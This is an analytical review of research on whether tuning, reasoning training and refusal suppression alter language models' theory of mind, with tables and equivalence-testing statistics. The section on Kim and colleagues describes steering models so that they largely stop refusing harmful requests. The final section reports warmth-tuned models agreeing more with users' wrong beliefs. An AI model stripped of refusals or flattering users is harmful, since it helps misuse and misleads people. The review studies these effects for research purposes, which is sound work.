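Researchers can test whether a model uses some information by running the model on two stories and copying part of the activations from one run into the other. For example, Anna might believe the cup is blue in the first story and green in the second. If copying activations from the second run into the first changes the model's answer from "blue" to "green", those activations affect the answer.

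Steele and colleagues copied only part of the activations at a word, rather than all of them. They trained an algorithm to find a subspace, a small set of directions, that was enough to change the answer, and kept the model's own parameters fixed. They found two kinds of subspace. The first, which they call the value slot, is at the color word and holds the color. The second kind, routers, is at the end of the question and determines whether the model retrieves the believed color or the real one.

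A swap has its own weakness, because a search may find directions that can force an answer but that the model doesn't normally use. The team's companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), cites a proof-like warning that a flexible enough search can match any network to any algorithm. The researchers therefore searched only for linear subspaces and compared them with random ones.

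They also removed the routers without copying anything in. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief router lowered accuracy on belief questions from 96 percent to zero, and removing the reality router lowered accuracy on reality questions from 100 percent to 2 percent. Removing random directions made almost no difference. This is better evidence that the model normally relies on the routers.

But an edit can raise a score without improving the model's grasp of beliefs. Kouwenhoven and colleagues calculated the average difference between OLMo 2 7B Instruct's activations after "thinks" and after an action verb. Adding this difference to the activations for stories with an action verb reproduced the bias that comes with "thinks", so the model did better if the character had missed the move and worse if the character had seen it.

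### The same parts before and after tuning

Steele and colleagues searched for the value slot in both the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The subspaces they found in the two versions differed no more than those from repeated searches of a single model. In both versions, a subspace trained on either belief or reality questions had 92 percent of its usual effect on the other type. They take this to mean that, for first-order beliefs, tuning changes what a prompt brings out rather than what the model represents.

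The value slot is an odd place to look for theory of mind, though, because it works the same way for belief and reality. The companion paper found that the same kind of mechanism also tracks what is true in a painting, a dream or the past. If fine-tuning doesn't change the slot, the model probably still stores colors in the same way, but that doesn't show it is still as good at working out what Anna believes.

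Tuning does seem to have changed this second process. When a text states Anna's belief directly, the model only has to store it, but when the text describes what she saw, the model has to infer the belief. In base models, a subspace trained on stated beliefs controlled inferred ones about as well as the reverse. In the tuned Qwen model, the subspace for inferred beliefs had 89 percent of its usual effect when applied to stated ones, while the subspace for stated beliefs had only 47 percent when applied to inferred ones. Steele and colleagues suggest that tuning added to the part specific to inference. The tuned OLMo-2-7B did not show this imbalance, so the change may be particular to Qwen.

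The comparison also leaves out the second-order questions on which tuning seemed to make the greatest difference. The researchers found that second-order beliefs use the same value slot as first-order ones, but only in the tuned Qwen model. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* traces how a model retrieves a character's belief when it reaches the question, but it also examines a tuned model, so it can't show what tuning changed.

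### An example from entity tracking

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) made a more complete comparison for a simpler ability in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They gave models texts describing the contents of seven boxes, such as "The apple is in box F, the computer is in box Q", and asked what one of the boxes contained. They identified 72 attention heads that together accounted for the full accuracy of the base model, Llama-7B. They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions, replacing the output of all other heads with its average.

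| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy with the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Nothing | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 72% |

The 72 heads accounted for most of the performance in every version of the model and had the same functions in each. When the researchers took the output of the object-retrieving heads in an arithmetic-tuned model and copied it into Llama-7B, Llama-7B did as well as the tuned model. They conclude that fine-tuning improved an existing mechanism instead of creating a new one.

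For the arithmetic models, this conclusion depends partly on what counts as new. Their circuits had 175 heads, compared with 72 in the base model's, and those 72 alone couldn't reach the arithmetic models' full accuracy. The chat-tuned Vicuna is a simpler case because its score and circuit were both almost the same as the base model's. Together, these similarities are much stronger evidence that the ability didn't change than a stable score alone would be.

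Prakash and colleagues caution that they studied only one task and three fine-tuned models. Nobody in their stories has a false belief, and none of the objects move. Keeping track of what is in each box may be necessary for the Sally-Anne test, but a model could do it perfectly and still fail to account for what Sally saw.

Probes on belief stories suggest that tuning has a larger effect. Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues compared how well probes could read beliefs from base and tuned models. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that representations of beliefs were better and more reliable in larger models and in instruction-tuned models. Representations of what an all-knowing reader would believe were fairly stable, but representations of other people's beliefs changed with irrelevant details of the prompt.

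This is compatible with the finding that tuning left the value slot unchanged, because the slot only holds a value, while the probes are meant to recover whose belief it is and what that person believes. The prompt could also account for part of the difference. A probe reads the activations that a particular prompt produces, so a prompt that a base model handles poorly can also make its representations look worse. Kim, Street and colleagues measured angles between internal directions, which likewise can't show what the model can do without behavioral evidence.

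A model may use one internal value for its answer and another for its reasoning. In a task with a rule about who receives an object of a given color, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* found separate subspaces for the color the model reported and the conclusion it drew. An experiment that measures only what the model reports could therefore miss a change in how the model uses a belief to predict behavior.

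### Does training a model to reason add a new ability?

Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before answering. They often reward the model for answers that a program can check, as in mathematics. De Haan and colleagues argue that this training makes theory-of-mind performance steadier without adding a fundamentally new kind of reasoning.

They start from an earlier finding that such training mainly helps a model reach solutions its base version could already find in some attempts. They also point out that earlier models did better on theory-of-mind tests when given prompts like "Let's think step by step", and infer that much of the necessary skill was already there. If so, a reasoning model would be one that no longer needs such prompts.

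De Haan and colleagues' own main evidence comes from comparing Claude with its reasoning switched on and off. On 14 items altered to mislead a model that relies on familiar patterns, Claude averaged 71 percent with reasoning and 50 percent without. Claude and nearly all the other models failed stories in which a container was transparent or an object lay on top of it, and reasoning did not help Claude with these. This fits the view that reasoning makes an existing skill more reliable but can't replace a missing one. De Haan and colleagues suspect the missing skill is the ability to picture a scene.

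They also cite benchmark results from Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues. On FANToM's strictest measure, which requires a model to get a whole set of questions right, o1-preview scored 44 percent and GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before it answers, scored 11 percent. A small gain in reliability can raise such a score a lot. A model that gets each of six independent questions right 80 percent of the time gets all six right only 26 percent of the time, while one that gets each right 95 percent of the time gets all six right 74 percent of the time. But reasoning doesn't guarantee consistency, since o1-mini and o3-mini also reason and scored lower than GPT-4o.

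Another benchmark in the same data, ParaphrasedToMi, complicates the argument further.

| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36% | 68% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64% |

With more reasoning, o3-mini's accuracy rose 37 points on false beliefs and fell 37 points on true ones. This is hard to call robustness, because the model became more inclined to conclude that a character was mistaken, much as OLMo 2 did after "thinks". More reasoning affected o1 differently, raising its accuracy on true beliefs from 37 to 49 percent and barely changing its accuracy on false ones.

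Kouwenhoven and colleagues also found that reasoning models were more accurate overall than base models but more sensitive to the verb. The reasoning models did worse on false-belief stories with an action verb and on true-belief stories. However, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, like Trott and colleagues, did not let the models reason before answering, whereas de Haan and colleagues tested them the way developers intend people to use them.

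Neither study shows whether reasoning training adds an ability. De Haan and colleagues had no base models to test, and Claude with its reasoning switched off is still a tuned model. The team proposes comparing reasoning models with their base versions on pass@k, the share of questions a model gets right at least once in k attempts. If the base model matches the reasoning model's score as k increases, it was already able to find the answers, and training only made it find them more often.

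This comparison works well for mathematics, where a lucky guess is unlikely. On a theory-of-mind question with two options, a model guessing at random has a 99.9 percent chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. The comparison would therefore need questions with many possible answers, or a rule that an attempt counts only if the model also correctly answers a linked set of questions about the same story.

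## Does suppressing a model's claims about minds leave its theory of mind intact?

Developers often train chat models not to claim that they are conscious or have emotions. Researchers from Google and several universities asked whether this training also makes the models worse at working out what people think. They concluded that it doesn't. This is the clearest claim so far that a model's theory of mind stayed the same while its dispositions changed.

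Kim and colleagues published the first results in March 2026. In July, Kim, Street and colleagues repeated the main comparison with a different scoring method and added a second way of changing what the models claim about themselves (*Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, 2026).

### Why the two might be connected

A chatbot that claims to be conscious can reinforce a user's delusions or lead people to trust it too much, so developers have good reasons to discourage such claims. But in people, attributing mental states to oneself is part of theory of mind. Some researchers also regard anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human-like minds in animals and objects, as theory of mind applied beyond humans. Training that targets one ability in a language model can also unintentionally change another. Kim and colleagues therefore worried that teaching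 a model to deny having a mind could make it worse at reasoning about other minds.

If suppressing a model's claims about minds damaged its theory of mind, undoing the suppression might repair the damage and raise its theory-of-mind scores. A fall in scores would need another explanation, such as the experiment itself harming the model.

### What the researchers compared

The team compared three tuned models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with a refusal-suppressed version of each. To make these versions, they altered each model's internal activity as it ran so that it largely stopped refusing requests.

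The models rated themselves from 0 to 10 on consciousness, sentience, agency, personhood and having a soul. In the July study, suppressing refusal raised the average self-rating from 2.17 to 4.77. The models also attributed more mind to chatbots, machines, animals and natural objects such as the ocean, and expressed more belief in ghosts, vampires and the like. Their ratings of humans rose only from 7.00 to 7.57, which was not statistically significant.

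Suppressing refusal affects what a model claims about itself. This may seem odd, because nearly all the harmful requests that the researchers used to locate the tendency to refuse concerned malicious activities, and about 98 percent of them did not treat the AI as human-like. Reluctance to claim a mind apparently depends on some of the same internal processes as reluctance to help with a crime.

The researchers found no significant change on the theory-of-mind tests. They used MoToMQA's true-or-false statements about mental states, HI-ToM's questions about nested beliefs and, in March only, SimpleToM's questions about what people know and will do. As controls, they used MoToMQA's factual statements and MMLU's exam-style questions.

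The table shows the change in percentage points after the researchers suppressed refusal, with 95 percent intervals in brackets. The March intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Test | March, written reasoning | March, direct answers | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoToMQA, mental states | +2.4 (−5.0 to +9.7) | −3.3 (−10.2 to +3.5) | −1.4 (−6.0 to +3.2) |
| HI-ToM | −4.2 (−9.1 to +0.8) | +2.0 (−1.7 to +5.7) | +0.2 (−1.8 to +2.1) |
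| SimpleToM | +0.8 (−2.4 to +3.9) | +0.3 (−1.4 to +2.1) | Not tested |
| MoToMQA, facts | +3.8 (−3.6 to +11.2) | 0.0 (−5.8 to +5.8) | +1.4 (−2.4 to +5.3) |
| MMLU | +2.1 (−1.1 to +5.4) | +1.6 (−0.9 to +4.0) | 0.0 (−1.7 to +1.7) |

### Could refusals or the format explain the result?

This design largely avoids prompts that suit one version better than the other, because both versions have the same trained parameters, receive the same prompts, and can follow instructions and reply in a chat.

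Missing answers can't explain much either. In March, 99.3 percent of the tuned models' answers and 99.5 percent of the refusal-suppressed models' answers were valid. These rates combine all the questions, so one test could have had more missing answers than the rest. But the published counts show that about 0.7 percent of the answers to the questions about minds were missing. If the overall rates include the theory-of-mind tests, very few answers to those tests can have been missing.

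In July, the engagement rate was 100 percent by design. According to the note under the results table, Kim and colleagues used log-probability scoring, but their methods section describes written reasoning on the same tests. The note is probably right, since it refers specifically to these results.

In March's runs, the estimated changes on MoToMQA and HI-ToM have opposite signs with and without written reasoning, which looks more like noise than a consistent loss or gain. Scores on the factual statements did not fall, which makes it less likely that a general decline in reading comprehension offset an improvement in reasoning about beliefs.

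The refusal-suppressed models could still have become more ready to agree without their score changing. They gave higher ratings to a wide range of things, from the free will of mountains to the existence of werewolves, and a general readiness to agree could explain part of this increase. MoToMQA is balanced between true and false statements, so gains on the true ones could offset losses on the false ones in the total score. Separate scores for true and false statements would reveal such a shift.

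Asking the models about properties unrelated to minds would also help. The team wrote questions of this kind, such as how durable the average robot is, but used them only to study the models' internal representations. If refusal-suppressed models also rated robots as more durable, it would be less clear that the increase in their consciousness ratings was specific to minds.

### How large a change do the results rule out?

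With written reasoning, MoToMQA scores rose by 2.4 points in March, with a standard error of 3.7. The 95 percent interval is therefore

2.4 ± 1.96 × 3.7, or about −5 to +10 points

If the original worry is right, scores should rise, so the upper end of the range matters most. These data don't rule out that the tendency to refuse had been lowering the models' scores by up to ten points.

On HI-ToM, the estimated change was −4.2, with a standard error of 2.5. The interval of about −9 to +1 nearly rules out the predicted rise but is consistent with a considerable fall. Kim and colleagues report a p-value of .063 in the text of the March paper, but the estimate and standard error in their table imply about .10. Both values are above the usual threshold of .05, but this is not strong evidence that nothing changed.

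A real fall would mean that suppressing refusal had damaged the models' reasoning, or that the mechanism behind refusal somehow helps it. This would contradict the claim that the intervention did not affect theory of mind, though it would not confirm the original worry.

The July results are more informative. With them, a rise of more than about three points on MoToMQA or two points on HI-ToM is unlikely, and the possible fall on HI-ToM is smaller. The refusal-suppressed models got three fewer of 210 MoToMQA answers right and one more of 600 HI-ToM answers right.

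The intervals narrowed because fewer answers changed. Test length was not the cause, since the published item counts are the same in both papers, with 70 mental-state statements and 200 HI-ToM questions for each model. Judging by the standard errors, about 190 of the 600 HI-ToM answers switched between right and wrong in March's runs with written reasoning, for a net loss of 25 correct answers, compared with about 30 switches in July.

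Much of the switching in March may have been chance, since a model that writes out its reasoning can reach a different answer each time. Running the unaltered model twice would show how much switching to expect from chance alone. The July results are precise only for choices between given options, so they do little to settle whether the models reason worse when they write out their reasoning. That condition produced the largest estimated loss on HI-ToM.

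The March analysis also corrects for the number of comparisons. This makes sense for a claim that something changed, because a researcher who runs many tests will find some differences by chance. But the correction also makes a real loss harder to detect, so it favors the conclusion that nothing changed.

### Were the tests able to show a change?

In July, the tuned models started at 78.6 percent on MoToMQA's mental-state statements, 87.6 percent on its factual statements, 40.5 percent on HI-ToM and 64.1 percent on MMLU. None of these averages is as low as guessing would give. HI-ToM's is low, but Saxena and colleagues point out that its questions have 15 options, so guessing would give only about 6.7 percent.

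The models could average 40.5 percent on HI-ToM and still be close to guessing on its hardest questions. One of the five questions about each story asks where the object really is, which requires no theory of mind. The example that Kim and colleagues print from this benchmark, about the real location of some grapes, is one of these. If the models got 90 percent of such questions right, they would need to get only 28 percent of the others right to average 40.5 percent.

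When He and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on HI-ToM in 2023, joint accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero as the questions became more deeply nested. If the small models in the 2026 studies follow a similar pattern, their scores on the most deeply nested questions had little room to fall. Pooling the levels also dilutes a loss on any one of them. If each level makes up a fifth of the questions, a ten-point fall on one level lowers the total by two points, which is about the largest fall consistent with the July study's interval. Scores for each level would show whether the total hides such a loss.

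In March, the team broke down the MoToMQA results by order and found a significant difference only at the sixth, the most complex. Each model had just 14 mental-state statements at each order. With five independent comparisons, there is also a 23 percent chance that at least one will be significant even if nothing changed. The sixth-order result is therefore worth following up but too weak to show a specific effect.

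SimpleToM has a different problem. The March study combined questions about whether a person is aware of something with questions about what the person will do. In Saxena and colleagues' study, Llama-3.1-8B was nearly perfect on awareness but did worse than guessing on behavior. If Llama-3-8B is similar, the awareness questions are too easy to reveal a small loss, and its behavior score could even rise if it could no longer follow the story and started guessing. SimpleToM's relatively narrow intervals are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that theory of mind stayed intact.

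Test scores also depend on the prompt. Saxena and colleagues raised Llama-3.1-8B's HI-ToM score from 41.4 to 60.3 percent by adding up to four solved questions about the same story to the prompt, so a score around 40 percent is not necessarily the best such a model can do. The tuned and refusal-suppressed versions could have the same default score but improve by different amounts with such help. Neither 2026 study tested this.

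### Did every model change in the same way?

The three models differ widely, which averaging over them hides. The table shows July's self-ratings, averaged over the five separate traits, and the changes in test scores from March's runs with written reasoning.

| Model | Self-rating, tuned | Self-rating, refusal-suppressed | MoToMQA, mental states | HI-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.7 | 6.0 | −8.6 | −0.5 |
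| Gemma-2-2B | 1.6 | 7.6 | +10.0 | −4.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0 | 0.8 | +5.7 | −8.0 |

Most of the rise in self-attributed mind comes from Gemma-2-2B. Gemma-2-9B barely changed, except that its rating of itself as an agent rose from 0.05 to 3.37. Its rating of its own consciousness went from 0.00 to 0.15, which is still a denial, so a stable theory-of-mind score in this model can't show what happens when such denials disappear. The ratings depend on the method, though. In March, with written reasoning, Gemma-2-9B's self-ratings rose by about 1.8 points and Gemma-2-2B's by about 3.2.

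Gemma-2-2B offers the best test because its claims changed most, but its theory-of-mind result is imprecise. It gained ten points on MoToMQA, with an interval of about −5 to +25. For a single model, 70 statements are too few to distinguish a small loss from a large improvement.

Llama-3-8B's results give the most reason to suspect a specific loss of theory of mind. After the researchers suppressed refusal, the model got six fewer of the 70 mental-state statements right but twelve more of the 70 factual statements, a rise of 17.1 percentage points. This pattern could mean that the model became worse at following beliefs but not facts.

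Neither change is significant after correction, though (adjusted p = .567 for mental states and .317 for facts). The contrast also stands out only after a search through many results, and any such search will turn up some large differences. Without written reasoning, the changes were in the same directions (−7.1 and +4.3 points) but also well within the range of chance. Researchers could test the pattern on new items, but it isn't evidence that Llama lost an ability.

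Kim and colleagues also compared the models and found no significant differences in how refusal suppression affected test scores. They took this as confirmation that the result holds across model families. But they estimated an 18.6-point difference between Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B on the mental-state statements, with an interval from about zero to 38. That interval is too wide to confirm that the models responded alike.

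### A second intervention did lower a score

In July, the team also changed the models' claims more directly, by pushing their internal activity towards states in which they affirm being conscious. This raised the average self-rating to 7.04, compared with 4.77 after refusal suppression. It also lowered HI-ToM accuracy by 6.8 points from 40.5 percent (interval −10.1 to −3.5, p < .001), a loss of about one in six correct answers.

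In the abstract and discussion, Kim and colleagues nevertheless describe theory of mind as unimpaired, and they acknowledge the exception only in a note under the results table. On MoToMQA's mental-state statements, the estimated change was −4.3 points, but the interval from −11.4 to +2.8 includes both no change and a serious loss.

The best defense of their conclusion is that this intervention may have damaged the model generally. HI-ToM's long stories require a model to track many movements and lies, so even a slight disturbance could cause errors that have little to do with beliefs. MMLU scores fell too, by 2.1 points, although the drop was not significant. The researchers chose the intervention's strength partly to keep MMLU accuracy close to normal, so MMLU is a poor measure of the general damage.

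HI-ToM's questions about the object's real location are a better control. If accuracy fell as much on these as on the belief questions, the models probably just got worse at following the story. If it fell only on the belief questions, the loss would be specific to theory of mind.

Theory-of-mind performance fell when the researchers encouraged claims of consciousness, whereas the worry was that discouraging such claims would harm it. The result gives no reason to think that developers must let models claim consciousness to keep their social abilities. But it does contradict the broader view that researchers can increase such claims without lowering theory-of-mind scores.

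### Is a refusal-suppressed model like the model before safety training?

Kim and colleagues use the refusal-suppressed model to simulate how the model would behave without safety fine-tuning. This goes well beyond what the experiment shows, because safety training changes many parameters and suppressing refusal leaves those changes in place. The refusal-suppressed model has also been instruction-tuned, and its behavior may differ from that of any earlier version.

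Suppose a model scored 50 percent on second-order beliefs before safety training and 40 percent after, because the training that taught it to refuse harmful requests also changed how it tracks what characters know. If that change doesn't depend on refusal, suppressing refusal won't reverse it. The model would score 40 percent with or without refusal suppressed, and the researchers would find no effect of safety training even though it had lowered the score.

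The best defense of the method is that, unlike an ordinary before-and-after comparison, it suppresses refusal while leaving the model's other chat habits largely fixed. This makes it a good test of whether the tendency to refuse limits a model's performance at the time it answers. The July results suggest that this tendency doesn't limit performance much, at least when the model chooses between options.

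The title of the July paper describes the intervention as restoring human beliefs, and the researchers refer to a recovery of mind attribution. But they did not give the questionnaires to the models before tuning either, so a higher rating after they suppressed refusal could be the return of an earlier disposition or a new one that the intervention created.

The higher ratings also do not always bring a model closer to people. In a survey of 500 US residents, the average rating for animals was 6.25. The tuned models gave animals 4.04, and suppressing refusal raised this to 5.59. For technology, the tuned models' 1.88 nearly matched the human average of 1.86, but suppressing refusal raised it to 3.66. If suppressing refusal only removed a distortion from safety training, it is unclear why it would make the models' ratings of technology less like people's.

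### Did the screening make a stable score more likely?

Changing a model's internal activity can easily break it, so the researchers accepted only interventions that hardly changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts. This was sensible, since we couldn't learn anything about safety training from a comparison with a model that produces gibberish.

But questions about where Benjamin thinks the grapes are or whether Arthur wanted to help Marta are also harmless prompts, so the selection favored interventions that don't change the answers to them. This makes a stable score less surprising than it would be if the researchers had chosen the intervention without regard to its effects on ordinary text.

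The screening did not guarantee the result, however. Questions about whether a cheetah has emotions are just as harmless, and the answers to them changed a lot. The screening prompts were ordinary instructions, not theory-of-mind items, and a small average change in a model's predictions can still flip its answers to difficult questions. It would help to know how much the predictions changed on the test items, especially since about 190 HI-ToM answers switched between right and wrong in March.

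### What do the angles show?

The researchers made one comparison with a model that had never been tuned. They compared the internal representations of the base and tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, but not their test scores.

For each version, the researchers calculated three directions, each the average difference in activations between two kinds of text. The safety direction comes from texts that refuse a harmful request and texts that comply with it. The mind-attribution direction comes from statements that affirm or deny that things such as robots have minds, and the theory-of-mind direction from correct and incorrect answers to MoToMQA statements. Two directions at 90 degrees to each other are unrelated, while two at a wider angle partly oppose each other.

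| Angle with the safety direction | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Mind attribution, average over layers | 100° | 110° |
| Theory of mind, average over layers | 86° | 86° |
| Mind attribution, layer 32 | 97° | 122° |
| Theory of mind, layer 32 | 85° | 77° |

Kim and colleagues conclude that tuning leads the model to represent mind attribution as if it were unsafe, while social reasoning remains independent of safety. The shift in mind attribution strengthens the analysis because it shows that the method can detect a change. They found no significant shift when they asked about physical properties of the same robots and animals, so the result doesn't seem to come from just mentioning robots.

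The average change for theory of mind hides a larger change at layer 32, though. The researchers measured alignment by the cosine of the angle, which is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones. The cosine rose by only 0.001 on average over the 32 layers, but by about 0.14 at layer 32, where the angle fell from 85 to 77 degrees. That rise is roughly a third of the size of the shift in mind attribution at the same layer, and changes in other layers must have cancelled most of it. The statistical tests also treat the layers as separate observations, although each layer builds on the output of the one before, so the p-values are less meaningful than they appear.

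The theory-of-mind direction may not capture theory of mind, either. The two sets of answers differ in correctness, so the direction might represent being right about a story in general. The researchers could have tested this by calculating a second direction from MoToMQA's factual statements. If the two directions were nearly the same, the angle would reveal little about mental states in particular.

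Even a perfect measure of the direction would not show how well a model infers beliefs, because the model could become much worse at this while the difference between its correct and incorrect answers stayed at 86 degrees to the safety direction. The angles might support a finding that base and tuned Llama-3-8B did equally well on MoToMQA, but the team did not report the base model's score.

### Was a direct comparison possible?

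Kim and colleagues explain that they limited the analysis of angles to Llama because they had no access to the base versions of the Gemma models. But the base version of Gemma-2-2B was available to Trott and colleagues, who tested the base and tuned versions of both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B on false-belief stories in their study of 41 models.

Comparing base and tuned models directly would not have been simple, because no single prompt suits both equally well. This is a good reason to study refusal suppression first. But the Google team already had a base Llama and could have scored it by the probabilities of the answer options, as they apparently did with the tuned models in July. Solved examples in the prompt could have made the task clear to the base model.

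Studies that follow a model through its training also suggest that tuning can have larger effects than suppressing refusal. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, for example, instruction and preference training helped OLMo 2 most on false-belief stories without the verb "thinks". Comparing a model with and without refusal suppression would probably miss such a gain, because both versions would have it.

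### The earlier models that did lose theory of mind

In the discussion section of their July paper, Kim and colleagues say that all the models they studied at the start of the project did worse on theory-of-mind tasks when claims of consciousness were suppressed. This changed with each new model release, and they call the result an engineering accomplishment. They don't name the earlier models or report their scores.

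This observation is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that social reasoning is mechanistically independent. If the earlier models did lose theory of mind, it is not separate from claims about minds in all language models. They may be separate in some models because developers changed the training data, the safety methods or something else between releases.

The losses could also have been due to chance. On a test as short as MoToMQA, a fall of several points in a single model is weak evidence of a real loss, and later results would tend to look better even if nothing had improved. The newer models may also be more capable and so lose fewer marks from the same disturbance. Without the data, outsiders can't tell these explanations apart.

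To its credit, the team mentions results that complicate its own conclusion. A real improvement across releases would be good news, because it would mean developers can discourage claims of consciousness without weakening a model's social reasoning. But the three models in the published comparison date from 2024 and have at most 9 billion parameters. If the effect changed between earlier releases, it could have changed again since then, in either direction. Developers of current models would have to repeat the comparison for each release.

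## What evidence would show that fine-tuning left the ability unchanged?

A developer who wants to show that a new release has kept its theory of mind must first decide how large a change would matter, because no test can prove that the change is exactly zero. A large enough test can show that the change is smaller than a chosen limit, such as five percentage points.

An ordinary significance test can't show that fine-tuning left the ability unchanged. It assumes that nothing changed and checks whether the data would be surprising in that case. With few items, it can easily miss a real change. Suppose fine-tuning lowers a model's accuracy by eight points, and a researcher gives both versions the same 70 items. If only one version is right on a fifth of the items, the researcher will find no significant difference about two times in three. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the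 Two One-Sided Tests* stresses that failing to find a difference does not necessarily support equivalence.

### How an equivalence test works

An equivalence test reverses the usual starting assumption of no change. It assumes that accuracy changed by at least a chosen margin and checks whether the data contradict this. The usual method uses two one-sided tests. With a margin of five points, the first assumes that fine-tuning lowered accuracy by at least five points, and the second that it raised accuracy by at least five. If the data contradict both, the researcher can conclude that the change was smaller than five points in either direction.

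If D is the observed difference, SE its standard error and m the margin, then at the 5 percent level both of these must hold:

(D + m) / SE > 1.645

(D − m) / SE < −1.645

This is the same as requiring the 90 percent confidence interval, D ± 1.645 × SE, to lie between −m and +m. In July, Kim and colleagues reported HI-ToM and MoToMQA results after suppressing refusal. The HI-ToM result would pass this test even with a margin of two points. The MoToMQA result would narrowly fail with a margin of five, because its interval runs from about −5.3 to +2.4.

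A difference can be statistically significant and still small enough to pass an equivalence test. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, found significant differences between the two languages for four models. No difference exceeded 4.8 points, and all four models passed with a margin of ten points.

Whether two models count as equivalent can depend on the margin chosen. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared how well ten pairs of models predicted text. All ten pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.03 on its measure of prediction error, but only five with a margin of 0.02. A researcher who chooses the margin after seeing the data can always find one that is wide enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) therefore uses margins calculated from the data only to state which effects the study rules out, not to claim equivalence.

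Researchers rarely set a margin in advance. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 claims that a compressed model (one stored less precisely so that it needs fewer computing resources) was as good as the original. None had a numerical margin set beforehand.

For theory of mind, a sensible margin depends on the starting score. If a model scores 40 percent on HI-ToM, a five-point margin would allow it to lose one in eight of its correct answers.

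### How many items does it take?

When both versions answer the same items, only the items that one version gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in scores. If the versions disagree in this way on a share p of n items, and the true difference is zero, the standard error is

SE = √(p / n)

If the versions before and after fine-tuning disagree on 20 percent of 70 items, the standard error of the difference in their scores is √(0.20 / 70), or about 5 points. The 90 percent interval extends almost nine points in each direction, so even if both versions had exactly the same score, the result couldn't show that the true difference is less than five points.

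To have an 80 percent chance of passing when the true difference is zero, a researcher needs

n = p × (1.645 + 1.282)² / m²

The 1.645 comes from the 5 percent significance level. The 1.282 allows a 10 percent chance on each side, or 20 percent in total, of failing to show that the change is within the margin. With 20 percent disagreement, a five-point margin requires 0.20 × 8.56 / 0.05², or about 685 items. The table gives rounded numbers for other cases.

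| Items on which the versions disagree | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 3 points | Margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 345 | 950 | 2,140 |
| 20% | 685 | 1,900 | 4,280 |
| 30% | 1,030 | 2,850 | 6,420 |

These numbers are minimums, because even a small real change in accuracy brings the difference closer to the margin, and the test then needs more items. If fine-tuning lowered accuracy by two points, a test with a five-point margin and 20 percent disagreement would need about 1,370 items instead of 685.

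Singh provides similar tables for common benchmarks, but the formula behind them uses 0.842 where the one above uses 1.282. With the smaller value, the chance of passing when the true difference is zero is only about 60 percent. An 80 percent chance requires almost 40 percent more items. For a two-point margin, MMLU would need about 3,000 items instead of 2,164.

Singh's data also show that a model's answers can change while its total score stays the same. In 145 of 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, the two had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different items right. In the most extreme case, 17 percent of the answers went from right to wrong and 17 percent from wrong to right. A study of fine-tuning should therefore report how many answers switched in each direction.

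Some of the answers a model switches after fine-tuning would have switched anyway, by chance. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured how often this happens by asking every version of a model each question twice. Switching suggests that fine-tuning changed something only if it happens more often than this chance rate.

### Shared stories and pooled models

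The formula assumes that the items are independent, but MoToMQA's 70 statements about mental states come from just seven stories. If fine-tuning makes a model misread one story, several answers can change together. A common approximation is that k questions per story multiply the variance by

1 + (k − 1) × r

where r is the correlation between changes on questions about the same story. With ten statements per story and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the 70 statements are only as informative as about 37 independent ones.

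*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives standard errors for paired comparisons with grouped questions. Kaplan asked most questions in six wordings and found that the similarity between answers multiplied the variance by up to three. In the example with a correlation of 0.1, a researcher would need about 1,300 statements from 130 stories instead of 685 independent ones. Adding statements about the same seven stories would help much less than writing new stories.

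Pooling several models also adds less information than it seems. If three models each judge the same 70 statements, they produce 210 answers, but those answers are still about only seven stories. An average across models can also hide a gain in one and a loss in another, so showing that a particular model kept its ability requires testing that model on enough items by itself.

### Why stable general benchmarks are weak evidence

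Developers often use general benchmarks to check for side effects of fine-tuning. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) showed how much these checks can miss.

The researchers started with five tuned models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, and 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots. They told GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbots' 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing the content. They then fine-tuned each model on the new replies and compared it with its original version on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

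| Test | Change after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Errors on medical questions | +8.6 points |
| Errors on common misconceptions | +8.4 points |
| Errors on conspiracy theories | +5.4 points |
| Errors on trivia | +4.9 points |
| Accuracy on MMLU and on math problems | Little or no change, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU |

These increases are large relative to the original models' error rates, which were between 4 and 35 percent on the first four tests. The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11 percentage points when the user stated a wrong belief, and to about 12 when the user expressed sadness.

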